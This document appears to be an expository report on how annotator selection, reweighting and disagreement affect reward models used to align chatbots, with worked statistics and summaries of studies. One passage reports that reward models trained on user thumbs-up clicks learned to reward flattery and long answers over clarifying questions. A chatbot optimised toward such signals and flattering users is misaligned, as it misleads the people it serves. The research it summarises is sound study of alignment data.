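Developers usually recruit annotators through a labeling vendor or a crowdwork platform, which limits the panel to people who do paid online tasks. OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of the respondents, 75% were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Ouyang and colleagues say they could not legally hire by demographic criteria. Instead, they asked applicants to name the cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, and considered the answers when hiring.

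Language and education narrow the pool further. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that labelers are usually expected to have a good education and excellent English. This makes sense for catching errors, but it excludes users who write to the system in broken English or in another language. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited people born in 75 countries, but all of them spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

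Developers then screen the people who applied, often dropping annotators who contradict themselves because they assume the labels are noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were pure noise, removing it should have left the averages roughly unchanged. The filter may still be justified, since an undecided person's label carries little information, but developers should know that it changes the result.

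On specialist questions, users often know more than annotators do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports that people without domain expertise could not easily rank some pairs of answers. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the knowledge to judge. This avoids bad labels but leaves the reward model with few labels on specialist questions.

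The prompts can be unrepresentative too. Labelers wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. The rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. About 96% of the dataset was in English.

Real use looks different, at least in the countries for which outsiders have good data. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. In every country, 55 to 64% of conversations were about personal matters, and coursework was about as common as work. The share of conversations in which people mainly express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, grew over three years from a few percent to roughly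 a fifth or more. The large public collections of chat logs give a different impression because their users chose a non-standard interface and tend to be technical.

The mix of prompts affects which model ranks highest. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold some conversations on any subject, some on their values and others on controversial topics. The model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the reverse. Even with representative annotators, a developer could easily pick the wrong model if the annotators' conversations covered different subjects from the users'.

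### Reweighting by group

Survey statisticians often correct an unbalanced sample by *poststratification*. The developer divides users into groups whose shares of the population are known, for example by country and age. The next step is to compute the panel's average within each group, and the last is to combine these averages using the population's shares in place of the panel's:

estimate = Σ P_g × ū_g,

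where P_g is group g's share of users and ū_g is the average among annotators from that group. This is the same as giving each annotator in group g a weight of P_g/p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the panel. A developer who is fitting a reward model can multiply each annotator's terms in the log-likelihood by that weight.

Suppose half of users are under 35 and half are older, but a panel of ten has nine younger annotators and one older one. The younger annotators get on average 0.2 more utility from reward model A than from reward model B, while the older one gets 0.3 more from B. A's average advantage across the panel is (9 × 0.2 − 0.3)/10 = 0.15. Weighting each age group by its share of users changes this to 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so B comes out ahead.

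That reversal depends entirely on one person. Let σ² be the variance between people within each group. The average of the nine has variance σ²/9 and the single older annotator has variance σ², so the reweighted estimate has variance

0.25 × σ²/9 + 0.25 × σ² = σ²/3.6.

This is the variance of a plain average over 3.6 people, so reweighting has cut the panel's effective size by almost two thirds. The general formula for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each annotator's weight. Here nine people have weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and one has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5, which gives 100/27.8 = 3.6 again.

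Reweighting is worthwhile only if the groups differ enough. Without it, the estimate has a bias of 0.4 (0.9 − 0.5) times the gap between the two groups' averages. Reweighting removes this bias but raises the variance from σ²/10 to σ²/3.6. With σ = 0.3, it lowers the expected squared error only if the gap is more than about 0.32. With a hundred annotators split 90 to 10, that threshold falls to 0.10. A very small panel may therefore give a more accurate estimate without reweighting, even if the developer knows it is unbalanced.

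Poststratification also rests on an assumption that more data from the same panel can't verify: within each group, people who annotate have the same average preferences as people who don't. In symbols,

E[u | group g, annotator] = E[u | group g].

People within a group can differ from one another, as long as those differences don't affect who annotates. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample shows how this condition can fail. They recruited through Clickworker, a crowdwork platform, and 77% of their Indian participants were men. Reweighting by gender would correct that imbalance, but everyone in the sample would still be someone who does paid micro-tasks. The researchers expect such people to be less likely than adults in general to hold salaried office jobs, and so to use ChatGPT less, and differently, for work.

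Broad groups are the most likely to hide such differences. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians on whether to keep privileges for the Bumiputera, a legal category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If a developer's Malaysian annotators all come from one of these groups, giving Malaysia its correct share of the total only amplifies that group's opinion.

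Finer groups make the assumption more plausible but are harder to fill. Twenty countries, six age bands and two genders make 240 groups, so a panel of 40 would leave at least 200 empty. The formula doesn't work when a group is empty, so the developer has to merge that group with another or predict its preferences with a statistical model. Both choices require further assumptions about which people have similar preferences.

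The developer also needs to know what share of users each group makes up. Kirk and colleagues partially corrected their British and American samples towards census figures, which suits a study of two national publics. A chatbot's users aren't a national public, and the developer may know their countries and languages but little about their education, religion or politics. The mix of prompts is easier to correct, because the developer can count topics in traffic and weight the labels to match.

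### When some users resemble nobody on the panel

Suppose the developer isn't willing to assume anything about the users whom the panel fails to represent. Call their share of the population q. Among the remaining users, reward model A has an average lead of Δ over B. Write δ for its lead among the unrepresented users, which nobody has measured. The lead in the whole population is

(1 − q)Δ + qδ.

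If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a person can gain at most 1 from either choice, so δ is somewhere between −1 and 1. The population's lead must therefore lie between

(1 − q)Δ − q and (1 − q)Δ + q.

For example, let each user get utility 1 from the reward model they prefer and 0 from the other, and suppose 55% of represented users prefer A. Then Δ = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. If q = 0.2, A's lead in the population can be anything from 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12 to 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28. That means between 44% and 64% of all users prefer A, so the developer can't tell which model most users prefer.

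The choice of A is secure only if the lower end is above zero, which requires

q < Δ/(1 + Δ).

For a lead of 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Larger leads tolerate more missing users:

| A's lead among represented users | A is secure if the unrepresented share is below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50% |

Hiring more annotators of the same kind doesn't narrow this range, because it only makes the estimate of Δ more precise. Sampling error in Δ widens the range further. If the panel is small enough that Δ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, the range at q = 0.2 grows to between −0.16 and 0.32.

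A is still the more cautious choice in the example. If the developer picks A and the missing users are as hostile to A as possible, average utility is 0.12 lower than under B. The corresponding worst-case loss from picking B is 0.28. The developer can therefore still make a decision, and can see from the calculation how much of its confidence comes from assuming that the missing users are like everyone else.

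The worst case is also extreme because it requires every missing user to get no benefit from A and the maximum benefit from B. If a developer can show that missing users favor B by at most b on average, A is still better across all users when q < Δ/(Δ + b). With Δ = 0.1 and b = 0.3, this holds as long as fewer than 25% of users are missing.

A small sample of the missing users can establish such a limit. Suppose the developer draws 67 of them at random and finds that they are on average indifferent between A and B. By Hoeffding's inequality, the bound used earlier for random panels, the developer can then be 95% confident that B's lead among all the missing users is at most 0.3. For this decision, those 67 people are more useful than thousands of extra annotators from the usual vendor. Drawing them at random is hard, because by definition the usual recruitment doesn't reach them.

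### How much the choice of annotators matters in practice

The bound covers the worst case, but two datasets show how far real groups of annotators differ. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the two experts on each MultiPref item with the two ordinary crowdworkers, all judging answers from six language models. Because two people can disagree, Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs of answers on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. For MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with experts they had recruited. On 246 similarly clear-cut items, these groups gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

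Expertise can't fully explain these figures, because two pairs of people from the same pool would also disagree sometimes. If every annotator independently picked the same favourite 80% of the time, and we ignore ties, two unanimous pairs would name opposite winners in about 11% of cases. So a reversal rate of 9.2% is compatible with experts and crowdworkers having the same preferences. But it does show that a label can depend heavily on which few people supplied it.

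This disagreement had almost no effect on the overall ranking of models. Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by win rate, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers', and got the same order. The order of the six models in MT-Bench also stayed the same. Switching groups changed the MultiPref models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and could easily have swapped places, so Jha attributes the unchanged order partly to luck.

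With more models, the gaps shrink and the order becomes less stable. Assuming models evenly spaced over the same range and normally distributed shifts, Jha estimates that switching groups has a 28% chance of changing at least one position among six models, 86% among ten and 99.97% among twenty. A developer choosing from a handful of clearly different reward models may therefore get the same winner from either group. Fitting a reward model is riskier because training uses each label separately. Jha suspects that the item-level differences carry over to the fitted model but did not train one to test this.

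Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring welfare itself. Their experiment used ratings that PRISM's participants gave in late 2023. For each small group of participants, they picked whichever of 21 language models the group rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited other people. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample roughly representative of the United States or Britain. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. The researchers repeated the draws many times to see the range of outcomes.

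Smaller random groups more often chose a model with lower average welfare, as the theory of random panels predicts. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the national sample than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Less expectedly, groups of white Americans made slightly better choices for the national sample than representative groups of the same size, but worse choices for people who weren't white. This may be because white people are a majority of the sample, so their favourite is often the overall favourite, and a more uniform group identifies it more reliably. A developer who looked only at average welfare would have seen no problem with the all-white panel.

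These results concern a choice among finished models. Each national sample had only about 300 people, so a panel of 100 was a large part of the population Kirk and colleagues tested it on. Real users differ much more from a vendor's workforce than these groups differed from each other. When the most popular model in the American data appeared next to three random others, people picked it at most 45% of the time, so even the best choice left most people with a model they liked less than an alternative.

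In 2022, the InstructGPT researchers also hired new labelers who contributed no training data and took no screening test. Like the original labelers, they greatly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built on. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened labelers, so screening hadn't produced an unusually like-minded group. But both groups came from the same vendors, and the comparison was easy. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time, and people with quite different values can agree that a model that follows instructions is better than one that often doesn't.

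Unlike these studies, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained separate language models on feedback from different groups of people. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, each person rating five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then trained seven small language models on feedback from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared.

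| Groups compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | liberal 0.049 higher |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | white 0.046 higher |
| Female and male | Toxicity | female 0.035 lower |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest. Replacing a five-point rating scale with a yes-or-no label changed toxicity by 0.044, about as much as replacing one group with another. The table doesn't rank whose feedback is best, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs and applied one standard to every model, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that the panel's composition changes the model's behaviour, but it does not establish whether conservative users would be happier with the model trained on conservatives' ratings, and population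 welfare depends on that.

### Asking the users themselves

If annotators are poor stand-ins for users, a developer can try to learn from users directly. For example, ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. These users know what they meant by their question, and their questions come from real use. But they aren't paid to read both answers, and many may click at random.

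Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones. The developer generates the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. Let μ be the share of comparisons that an attentive person would award to the stronger model, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (clicks at random) to 1 (always judges properly). The user then picks the stronger model with probability

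1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks it 74% of the time, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it only about 55% of the time. The method estimates each person's η from their record of clicks, and the developer discards the users with the lowest estimates.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They generated the attentive choices with a reward model and the careless ones at random. Training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive gave a better language model than training on everyone. In four main tests, this filtering raised the win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5, attentive and careless users looked identical, and filtering didn't help.

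The simulated users all had the same taste, so the tests could not show what happens when tastes differ. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style as much as the stronger model's has a personal μ of 0.5 and picks each model half the time, like someone who clicks at random, so the filter would discard them. Cai and Li suggest clustering users or accounting for their prompts when μ varies, but the basic filter can recreate the selection bias that asking users was meant to remove.

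Some companies use simpler reactions from live traffic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "love" reaction. The developers combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the trained model received more "love" reactions. This result comes from real users, but it measures only the signal the system was trained to increase, and only some users leave reactions.

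*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a system for improving chatbots in production, found similar signals too unreliable to optimise directly. Its models of thumbs-up clicks and of whether users continued a conversation agreed well with the ordinary reward model in comparisons of finished chatbots, but they had several faults as training targets. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the models favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the models rewarded flattery. The rate of positive clicks also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict clicks by recognising the activity without judging the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* kept the signals only as an extra score for ranking sampled answers.

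### Placing new users from a few answers

A less demanding approach asks each new user for a handful of comparisons and infers the rest from people who answered similarly. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses a low-rank reward model for this. The developer first fits K basic reward functions, V₁ to V_K, to a large dataset with many annotators. Person n's reward is then a weighted sum,

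R_n = w_n1 V₁ + … + w_nK V_K.

A new person needs only K weights of their own, because the basic functions stay fixed. Freedman cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that ten comparisons were enough to infer a user's weights.

This could make it easy to include many people who would never work as annotators, but it can't capture a preference that the original panel lacked. If none of the original annotators cared how an assistant talks about religion, the basic functions may not distinguish a reverent answer from a flippant one, and in that case no choice of weights will. The method would assign a devout user the weights that best fit their ten answers, with no sign that something was missing. That user still belongs to the share q in the earlier bound.

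Freedman's demonstration used simulated annotators. She set their weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, to imitate people of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. This shows that the procedure runs and that the make-up of the group can change its decisions. To test the procedure on real users, a researcher could hold back the data from a whole population, such as speakers of one language, fit the basic functions without it, and measure how well a few answers from each of those people predict their other choices.

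### Simulated users

The cheapest substitute is a language model that simulates the missing users or judges answers on their behalf, but Jha's study gives reason for caution. Three language models judged pairs from MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A model judge can therefore favour one group's preferences over another's without being instructed to. The verdicts were also unstable. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict on 24 to 45% of pairs, and when Jha changed only the format in which one judge had to reply, it gave the same verdict just 47% of the time.

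Language models also seem to have a narrower range of preferences than people, according to a five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues that Ali and colleagues cite. A thousand simulated users may therefore be more like a few people repeated many times. Simulated users are least reliable for groups that appear rarely in the training data, and a vendor's workforce is likely to miss many of the same groups.

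A developer can still use simulation to look for prompts on which users might disagree, and then ask real people about those prompts. To replace real people with simulation, the developer would first need to compare the simulated choices with those of randomly drawn members of the missing group. That comparison would require recruiting about 67 people, as many as the simulation was meant to replace.

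## What disagreement among annotators reveals

Even a representative panel will disagree on many questions, and a developer who wants a single reward model has to decide how to interpret the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often annotators disagreed in two datasets with several annotators on every item. Annotators preferred opposite answers on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and on 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 pairs from NVIDIA. These figures leave out pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

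### Four causes of a split vote

Suppose three of five annotators prefer the more cautious of two answers about a medicine, and two prefer the franker one. One of those two annotators may have clicked the wrong button or missed an error. The prompt may be ambiguous, and some annotators may have imagined a worried parent asking while others imagined a pharmacist checking a dose. Some may have no real opinion and pick whichever answer looks tidier. Or all five may have understood the answers and hold settled but different views about how much risk adults should be free to take.

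The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. If an annotator made a mistake, more votes will usually correct it. If the prompt was ambiguous, the developer needs to rewrite it or have the assistant ask what the user meant. If an annotator had no opinion, their label contains almost no information about their welfare. Only settled differences in values create a real conflict between users, where any choice leaves some of them worse off.

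Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for causes by reading samples of disputed pairs. A pair could have several causes, and the most common ones were matters of style:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
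| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. Three of the researchers labelled the same pairs independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58 to 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When one answer is much longer than the other, length may explain the disagreement, but that doesn't show that any annotator has a stable preference about length.

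### Why one label per person is not enough

As with the earlier split of 75 to 25, the same vote can come from people who all lean mildly one way or from two firm camps. For one pair of answers, let p be the probability that a given person picks the cautious answer when asked. If 60% of labels favour it, everyone may have p = 0.6, or 60% of people may have p = 1 and the rest p = 0. One label per person can't separate these populations, however many people the developer asks, but a second label can:

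| Result | Everyone unsure | Two firm camps |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer on the first label | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious answer both times | 36% | 60% |
| Frank answer both times | 16% | 40% |
| Different answers | 48% | 0% |

Let μ be the average of p across the population. If a person's two answers are independent given their p, the chance that both are cautious is

E[p²] = μ² + Var(p).

Without any lasting differences between people it would be μ². The excess, which is the covariance between a person's two answers, therefore equals Var(p), the amount of persistent disagreement. (A variance of the same kind, taken over many items, is what made long labeling sessions uninformative in the clustering formula.) If a share s of people switch between the two labels, the developer can calculate it as

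Var(p) = μ(1 − μ) − s/2.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a more general version of this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Anonymous forced choices determine only the average direction of preference, while repeated choices by the same annotator also determine how much of the disagreement persists. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related impossibility result about strength of preference. Without information about which annotator gave which label, M-estimators, which minimise an average loss over the data and include the usual maximum likelihood fit, cannot consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between annotators.

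Asking annotators the same question twice can show whether they disagree because they are unsure or because they hold firm, opposing views, and 20 people can be enough. If everyone is unsure and answers at random, about ten will switch answers. If there are two firm camps and each answer has a 5% chance of being a slip, about two will. A developer who concludes that annotators are unsure whenever more than five switch will be wrong about 2% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

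Intermediate results are harder to interpret. A switching rate of 20% could mean that 40% of people choose at random while the rest never switch, or that everyone has a firm view and answers against it by mistake about 11% of the time. Two answers per person are enough to estimate the mean and variance of p, but not its whole distribution. With five or six answers each, the people choosing at random would stand out because they keep switching. Annotators may remember what they chose and repeat it to seem consistent, so the developer should space the repeats out.

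Repeated comparisons are also hard to get from ordinary users. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) is about how many comparisons each user must supply on the same task before a developer can rank models by average utility. Even a platform with very many comparisons may have few repeated ones from any single user, and one user's data may not help a developer learn another's preferences.

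### When both answers are acceptable

A forced choice can hide a lack of preference. If 20% of people prefer the cautious answer and 80% are indifferent and choose at random, the vote is 60 to 40 for the cautious answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators abstain reveals the indifferent share directly.

In their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues asked 20 participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, instead of forcing them to choose one. Three people judged each prompt. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges, so a developer who kept only the top answer would have discarded another with majority support. On 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for first, so choosing a top answer would have been arbitrary.

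The 79% figure is weaker evidence of a hidden consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted each one independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-supported answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer about corporate norms, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business communication. But someone who accepts both answers may strongly prefer one, so acceptability can't replace a measure of how much people value each answer.

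### What repeated and reworded questions show

Ghafouri and colleagues searched public data and found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once on a 100-point scale. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 involved content on which nobody would plausibly have a preference. One participant, for example, rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the researchers thought the person had formed a preference on the spot and weighed different considerations each time. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

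The scores disagreed in all 44 of these cases, so the cases don't show that most labels are meaningless. They do show that some of the variation in a dataset is within individual annotators rather than between them.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found prompts that made the same request in different words. The same annotator's ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls the maximum harm rating of 100 and gave an equivalent request 0.

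Neither test detects every cause of disagreement. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Their disagreement looks like a conflict of values but may disappear once the developer explains which kind of help to judge. An annotator who deliberately exaggerates to influence the reward model can also do so consistently. Putting these points together gives a rough guide:

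| Cause | Asking the same person again | Clarifying the prompt or criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually the person's normal answer | Little effect |
| Ambiguous item | Often the same answer | Disagreement shrinks |
| No settled opinion | Answers vary | Answers may follow the wording |
| Settled values | Same answer | Disagreement remains |

### What five votes show about the population

Even if every label reflects a settled view, a small panel's vote on one item leaves the population's view very uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the usual exact method, gives the range of population support reasonably compatible with the vote. For a 3–2 vote, the lower limit is the level of support at which three or more of five annotators would vote in favor only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the level at which three or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time.

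| Panel's vote | Population support for the winner (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 2–1 | 9% to 99% |
| 3–0 | 29% to 100% |
| 3–2 | 15% to 95% |
| 5–0 | 48% to 100% |
| 24–16 | 43% to 75% |
| 60–40 | 50% to 70% |
| 600–400 | 57% to 63% |

After a 3–2 vote, the developer can't rule out that five in six users prefer the losing answer. Even a 5–0 vote doesn't establish, at this level of confidence, that most users prefer the winning answer. These intervals assume a random panel, so they don't account for the selection biases that affect real panels.

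A developer can learn much more about the average rate of disagreement than about disagreement on any one item. Two randomly drawn people disagree on an item with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If two new randomly drawn annotators judged each of ten thousand items, the fraction of items on which they disagreed would be a precise estimate of the average rate, but the developer still wouldn't know which items divide the public.

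In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test data, the crowdworkers disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers think that annotators set different thresholds for hatred. If disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, each pair would account for about a third, so the concentration on this pair is real but moderate.

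Muhumuza and colleagues' best evidence against misreading comes from the words annotators highlighted to justify their labels. When two annotators disagreed at this boundary, their highlights overlapped by at least half in 58% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had apparently noticed the same content and judged it differently. But the researchers acknowledge that with three annotators per post they can't distinguish different thresholds from noise, since a 2–1 vote may mean only that one person misread the post.

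The same limit makes their results on classifiers hard to interpret. Three models were about 80% accurate on posts where the annotators agreed but only 55 to 58% accurate on the others. The researchers attribute this gap to majority voting, which none of their training methods could repair. However, they scored the models against the majority of three votes, which is itself unreliable. Suppose there are two possible labels and a share p of the population prefers the first. Among posts with a 2–1 vote, the first label wins with probability

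p²(1 − p) / (p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²) = p.

If 60% of people prefer one label, a model that always gives that label will match only 60% of the votes. A low score on disputed posts may therefore be weak evidence of the model's quality.

### Reward models on contested pairs

In principle, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to every individual label should give nearly equal rewards to two answers that split the vote evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens with reward models from 2024, including several they trained from Llama 3 8B. They treated a small gap between the two answers' rewards as a sign that annotators had disagreed.

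Success was measured by the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair looks more contested, judged by the reward gap, than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on all the individual labels scored 0.44 and 0.49. The reward gap therefore did not help identify disagreement, even when the training data included the dissenting votes.

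The gaps on contested pairs were also large. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong and opposite preferences. This may be because a network learns general features that often win, such as thoroughness, and rewards them equally on prompts where people disagree about them. A language model trained on such rewards has nearly as strong an incentive to take sides on a contested question as to correct a clear mistake.

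Automated judges had the same fault of picking a winner about as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A language model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to compare answers in MultiPref picked a winner on 74% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed.

### A distribution of reward for each answer

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) replace each answer's single reward score with a probability distribution, which they learn from the usual anonymous comparisons. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. They also prove that the ordinary pooled model ranks answers by Borda count.

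In the simpler version, the distribution is normal, and the network predicts its mean m and standard deviation v. Answer x beats answer y with probability

Φ((m_x − m_y)/√(v_x² + v_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and deviations that make the observed choices most probable. A second version divides the reward scale into steps and predicts the probability of each step.

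The developer can then choose by a low quantile instead of the mean. Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The 0.01 quantile, the level that reward falls below 1% of the time, is 2 − 2.33 × 2 = −2.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so a cautious developer would choose B despite its lower mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH data, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and concealed which criterion applied. The share of variation in reward that the answers explained was 0.53 on the combined data, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, so the method detected that information was missing. They then tried prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful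 answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Choosing by the 0.01 quantile reduced this to 13% with the stepped version and 20% with the normal version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, which is simpler than a difference in values. When anonymous labels from many people produce a wide distribution, the method can't distinguish conflicting preferences from confusion. Its estimate of the spread also depends on its assumptions. For a single pair of answers, a mean reward gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 2 predicts the same 69% vote as a gap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Separating these cases requires comparing many pairs and assuming that the rewards of different answers vary independently.

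Zhang, Wang and colleagues relaxed that assumption because people tend to judge similar answers alike. They also trained on ties and on how strongly annotators preferred an answer. These changes raised the score for finding contested pairs in MultiPref from 0.55 with the original method to 0.62. A related model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point scores reached 0.65. These models detect some disagreement, but a developer relying on them would still misclassify many pairs.

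Judging answers by a low quantile of reward protects only people whose objections appear in the labels. If nobody on the panel has a drug allergy, a careless answer about medicines may look safe even at its 0.01 quantile. The rule can also reject an answer that helps nearly everyone, and so raises average welfare, because a few people dislike it or a few labels are wrong.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

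*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) links each rating to the annotator who gave it and to that annotator's characteristics, such as gender or political affiliation. A developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new item and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median result, along with individual jurors' predicted ratings.

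"Jury Learning" tests a system that lets people choose the mix of annotators whose predicted ratings decide whether an online comment is toxic. Eighteen online community moderators designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

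The 14% figure shows that the jury's composition matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, because there was no independent standard for who should be on the jury. The method has the developer make that choice explicitly. A developer who wants to serve the whole population could assign seats in proportion to each group's share of users. Someone moderating harassment might give more seats to the people it usually targets.

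All the jurors come from the original annotators. A group that supplied no labels can't be represented, and a group that supplied only a few people will have those same few on every jury. Raising a group's representation 31.5 times therefore places great weight on a small sample, with the same loss of precision as reweighting an unbalanced panel. The method also can't show whether a group's annotators think like its other members. HateXplain doesn't record annotators' backgrounds, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not test juries on it.

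### A set of reward models that matches the split

Halpern and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit several reward models whose disagreements match the annotators'. Their method uses the share of annotators who preferred each answer in a pair, without needing their identities, and assigns each model a weight. The set of models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the models that score one answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer that answer.

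If 60% of people prefer x to y, a single model that ranks x above y implies a share of 100%, giving a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. Two equally weighted models that disagree imply a share of 50%, which reduces the error to 0.01. A few models are enough for good calibration on average. If we could draw k people at random and copy their preferences exactly, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of the population that prefers x. This is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 people would bring the expected error down to 0.01 or less for a population of any size. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of models whose size is proportional to 1/ε can always achieve an average error of ε.

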